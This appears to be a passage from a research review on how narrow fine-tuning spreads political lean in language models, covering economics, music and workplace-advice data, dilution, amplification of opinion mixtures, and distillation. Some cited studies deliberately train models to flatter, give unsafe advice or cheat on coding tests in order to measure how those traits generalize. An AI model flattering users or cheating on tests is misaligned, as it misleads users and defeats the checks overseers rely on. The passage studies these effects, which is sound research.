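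The training data doesn't have to be AI-written. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 147 questions and answers published by right-leaning think tanks raised the share of its answers scoring at least 0.7 on the extreme prompts from 0.4% to 24.7%. Fine-tuning it instead on 92 from left-leaning think tanks raised the share to 5.1%. But these texts are openly political, so these results are weaker evidence of how far the effects of training on a narrow subject can spread.

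### Country music and workplace advice

Even training data about music can shift a model's politics. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about musical taste. In one version the speaker prefers country music, and in the other hip-hop, pop and indie. The country version moved the model 0.30 to the right on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment.

They then gave the models a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The original GPT-4.1 agreed 86% with the Greens, its closest match, and 24% with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. After training on the country-music answers, it agreed 18% with the Greens and 89% with the AfD, although the training data was in English and mentioned no policies.

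The labels "left" and "right" for music rest on a stereotype. Without seeing the labels, six models from different companies put the music answers and the paired answers in the forced-choice test on the same side 92% of the time. Because the raters were language models, this shows only that the association is common in the text such models learn from, not that people who like country music hold these opinions.

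In Terry's experiment with sports teams, two opposite sets of favorites moved a model in much the same direction. This is not a clear counterexample, because his training answers only named a team. The music answers also give reasons and have a tone, with praise for "real songs with real instruments" and a complaint about filthy lyrics, so they reveal much more about the speaker.

Workplace advice is a more likely source of accidental shifts. The researchers wrote 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant, on subjects such as hiring and performance reviews. One warns that ending remote work would be hardest on caregivers and disabled employees. A model trained on these answers moved left about 90% as far as the one trained on left-leaning economics. Practical business and finance answers with a left or right slant shifted models about three-quarters as far as the academic ones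 did. A company could easily train a model on such text because it likes the advice, without thinking of it as political.

### Adding neutral examples

A common remedy is to dilute narrow training data with general examples. Graham and colleagues combined the 200 economics answers with 200 answers to programming and how-to questions. This lowered the right-leaning model's average shift from 0.20 to 0.02, and only its answers on the environment and science still shifted by more than chance would explain. The left-leaning model's average shift fell only from 0.20 to 0.10, and its answers still shifted on all ten subjects.

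The researchers think the remedy worked better for right-leaning training because that training has to work against GPT-4.1's existing left lean. The original GPT-4.1 also wrote the neutral answers, so they may have helped mainly by training the model to keep answering as it did before.

The right-leaning model's extremity score on the hard-right prompts fell from 0.40 to 0.22, still above the original model's 0.14. The team didn't repeat the hard-left prompts, so it is unknown whether dilution makes the left-leaning model less extreme on those.

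### What kind of speaker would write this?

The leading explanation, as with models fine-tuned on a group's posts, is that the model infers what kind of speaker would write the training answers and then answers as that speaker on everything else.

A simple calculation shows how weak clues could add up. Suppose that each training answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from a conservative as from a liberal, and that the answers are independent clues. Starting from even odds, the odds after n answers are

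1.1ⁿ to 1

After five answers the odds are only 1.6 to 1, but after 200 they are about 190 million to 1. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, and answers by the same author are not independent clues. Still, the calculation shows how 200 answers could identify the speaker's politics when five could not.

Several results fit this account. The team also trained a model on answers by a snob who looks down on popular music. The model moved to the right on personal relationships but slightly to the left on the environment, a mix one might expect of some professors. If training had only pushed the model along a single left-right axis, its views on both subjects should have moved in the same direction.

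The tone of the training data also mattered. In a separate experiment on food safety, the researchers rewrote accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing the facts. The model trained on these answers became much more credulous about alternative medicine, religion and architecture.

The evidence on tone in the economics experiment is mixed. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in an ordinary chatbot's voice, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13, which fits the idea that a familiar voice gives the model less evidence that the speaker is different. But on the test with paired answers, the rewritten version produced a larger shift than the original, 37 points compared with 27.

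One result suggests a shallower cause. At a fork in the road, the right-trained models chose to turn right more often, and the left-trained models chose left more often. People aren't known to turn one way or the other because of their politics, so the models may simply have learned to link the word "right" with right-wing text. Similar links could explain some of the other shifts.

### Newer evidence on how traits spread

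Two recent papers test related ideas on other kinds of behavior. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when nobody instructs it otherwise, and that this persona influences its behavior under every other instruction. The effects of training that changes the default persona should therefore spread widely, while the effects of training under an instruction that calls up a very different persona should stay more contained.

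They tested this with 15 instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant" and instructions to play various characters, and four behaviors, including flattery, cheating on coding tests and mentioning goblins. They trained two models on every combination, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each instruction moved a model's internal activity from its default state. The further an instruction moved it, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that instruction, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

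The researchers also trained a model to ignore an instruction to be a playful mentor, then trained it to cheat under that instruction. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 points more common under that instruction than under others, but with it the difference disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause themselves.

The economics answers came with no special instruction, so on this theory training on them changed the model's default persona, and their effects should spread widely. But Zhao and colleagues tested no political views, and they studied whether a behavior spreads from one instruction to another. The economics experiment tested whether opinions spread from one subject to another.

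Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, did examine spread between subjects. They trained models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. Across five models and many training settings, the rates followed roughly one line for each pair of subjects:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

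Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. For example, if α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so on 31% of home repair questions. If the medical rate were 90%, the home repair rate would be 61%.

This makes the spread fairly predictable, but also means that many ways of reducing it reduce the intended learning too. Using LoRA adapters instead of full fine-tuning barely changed the relationship between the two. For unsafe advice, training only the model's last three layers reduced the spread for a given amount of learning, but for flattery the choice of layers made almost no difference.

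We would expect a regular pattern if the model learns one general trait, but the pattern doesn't show that the trait is a speaker. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test political personas either, and Graham and colleagues leave the cause of their results open. To test the idea directly, researchers could look inside a politically shifted model for a single internal pattern that represents the speaker, remove it, and check whether the answers about crime and the environment return to normal.

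Barrie and Cerina found that language models link opinions too tightly, so even if the account is right, the inferred speaker may be a stereotype. A real economist who favors free markets may well be liberal about crime, but a model that has learned an exaggerated link between the two issues would move right on both.

### Answers more lopsided than the data

The economics data consistently took one side, but real training data usually mixes opinions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's lean matches the mix of opinions in its training data. It used OpinionQA questions where the most common answers in two groups were on opposite sides. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

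For each pair, they trained models on half of the questions, rewording each in 25 ways, and kept the other half for testing. They made eleven versions of the training data, with the first group's answers making up from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points and the second group's answers making up the rest.

They measured a model's lean with an agreement score:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

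Amplification here is measured against the training data, not a prompted model. If group 1 supplied more than half of the training answers, the amplification score is the agreement score minus group 1's share. If it supplied less than half, the score is group 1's share minus the agreement score.

In one case, Democratic answers made up 60% of the training data. The model's agreement score was 0.72, so about 72 of 100 answers matched the Democrats and 28 matched the Republicans. The amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. The highest possible amplification score for this mixture is 0.40, for a model that always gives the Democratic answer.

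Liu and colleagues combined three training methods. Imitation is the ordinary fine-tuning used in most of the earlier cases. Preference training, which Weeber and colleagues used with party manifestos, favors a chosen answer over a rejected one. In reward training, the model generates eight answers, and training favors those that match a target drawn at random from the mixture. The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over three models and the three pairs of groups.

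| Training path | Questions in the training data | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Imitation, then preference | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Imitation, then reward | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Imitation, preference, then reward | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Imitation, reward, then preference | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions in the training data, all five paths made the models more lopsided than the data. On new questions, the models still leaned toward the group with more answers, but usually by less than the mixture would suggest.

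Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model trained on a 60/40 mixture matches the data exactly, giving the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question. Its most probable answer is then always the Democratic one, so its amplification score is 0.40.

Liu and colleagues also found amplification, though less of it, with a score based on the models' full answer distributions. That score has a similar problem because it measures closeness to the real groups, whose answers often barely differ. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options, a model that gives that option a 60% probability already favors it more than Democrats do and gets an agreement score of 1.

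The scoring explains less about models that have had preference training. These models put most of their probability on one answer even when the data was evenly split, while models trained only by imitation spread it across the answers. If a chatbot always shows its most probable answer, users get one-sided answers from either kind of model.

Training the models to write out their reasoning before answering reduced the problem. Their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture on the questions in the training data. The models still learned to lean further toward a group as its share of the data grew.

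A more serious limitation is that the lean usually reversed when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. The models had therefore partly learned to prefer certain option numbers, such as 1 over 4, rather than certain opinions. This preference could also explain some of the lean on new questions.

### Which methods restored balance

Whether evenly mixed data corrects a model that already leans to one side depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 with leans ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each further on every mixture.

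A second round of imitation training, on data with 40% to 60% of the answers from each party, removed the lean in every case. Preference training on evenly mixed data left the lean almost unchanged. Correcting a strong lean required a clear majority of answers from the other side.

Some versions that went through reward training could not reach balance with any mixture. The method trains the model on the differences in reward among eight answers it generates. If all eight are the same Republican answer, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them, and it never produces the Democratic answer that would earn a reward.

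Imitation followed by preference and then reward training amplified the lean in the data mixture least, but it also preserved an existing lean most strongly. Imitation alone was the most reliable way to correct an existing lean, though it amplified the mixture's lean a lot.

A corrected model may also keep traces of its earlier political lean. Halving the effect of the second round of training switched about half of the answers back in models whose lean that round had reversed, but changed almost none in models whose lean had stayed the same.

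Adding general exam questions didn't solve the problem, even when they outnumbered the opinion questions five to one. Neutral data helped considerably in the economics experiment, but that experiment measured political lean on subjects outside the training data, while Liu and colleagues measured it on the questions they had used for training. Neutral data may help keep a lean from spreading to other subjects without removing it where the model learned it.

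### Passing a lean to another model

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. To test whether this passes on opinions, Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets: sentence puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers, none of which were to opinion questions.

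The smaller models still picked up some of the lean. On the opinion questions that the larger models had trained on, larger models with opposite leans differed by 62.8 points in their agreement scores. The smaller models trained on their answers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. The effect is small, at 2% to 9% of the original difference, but it appeared with all three kinds of questions, including mathematics.

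The larger models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers, and the smaller ones may have picked up some of that preference. Testing the smaller models with the options in reverse order would help separate this preference from opinion. In the meantime, a developer can't assume that a model trained only on another model's mathematics is free of the other model's politics.

### Keeping a viewpoint where it belongs

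A developer who wants a model to take a right-leaning view of taxes without changing its views on other subjects can't ensure that just by limiting the training data to taxes. Reading the data won't reveal a shift on other subjects either, because each economics answer is reasonable by itself. The developer has to test the trained model on subjects the data never mentions, using more than one kind of test.

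Mixing the original model's own answers to ordinary questions into the training data is the best-supported precaution so far. Zhao and colleagues tried much the same thing with the goblin model, which they had trained under the instruction to be a helpful assistant. Under other instructions, it mentioned goblins in 39% of its answers. Adding the original model's ordinary answers cut this to 4%, without making goblins rarer under the training instruction. Their theory also suggests training the economics answers under a distinctive instruction, such as to answer as a free-market economist, and omitting that instruction for other subjects. Nobody has yet tested whether this would keep a political viewpoint from spreading to those subjects.

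A developer who wants a simulated conservative will want some spread to other subjects, because real conservatives have views on crime as well as taxes, and the model's views should match theirs. But a model that leans further in a group's direction doesn't necessarily match the group better. Graham and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of Americans in OpinionQA, using a score where 1 is a perfect match. Right-leaning economics brought GPT-4.1 closer to Republicans, from 0.662 to 0.703. Left-leaning economics moved it slightly away from Democrats, from 0.709 to 0.701, and further from Republicans. The balanced answers brought it closer to both parties, and its score with Democrats, 0.724, was higher than with the left-leaning answers.
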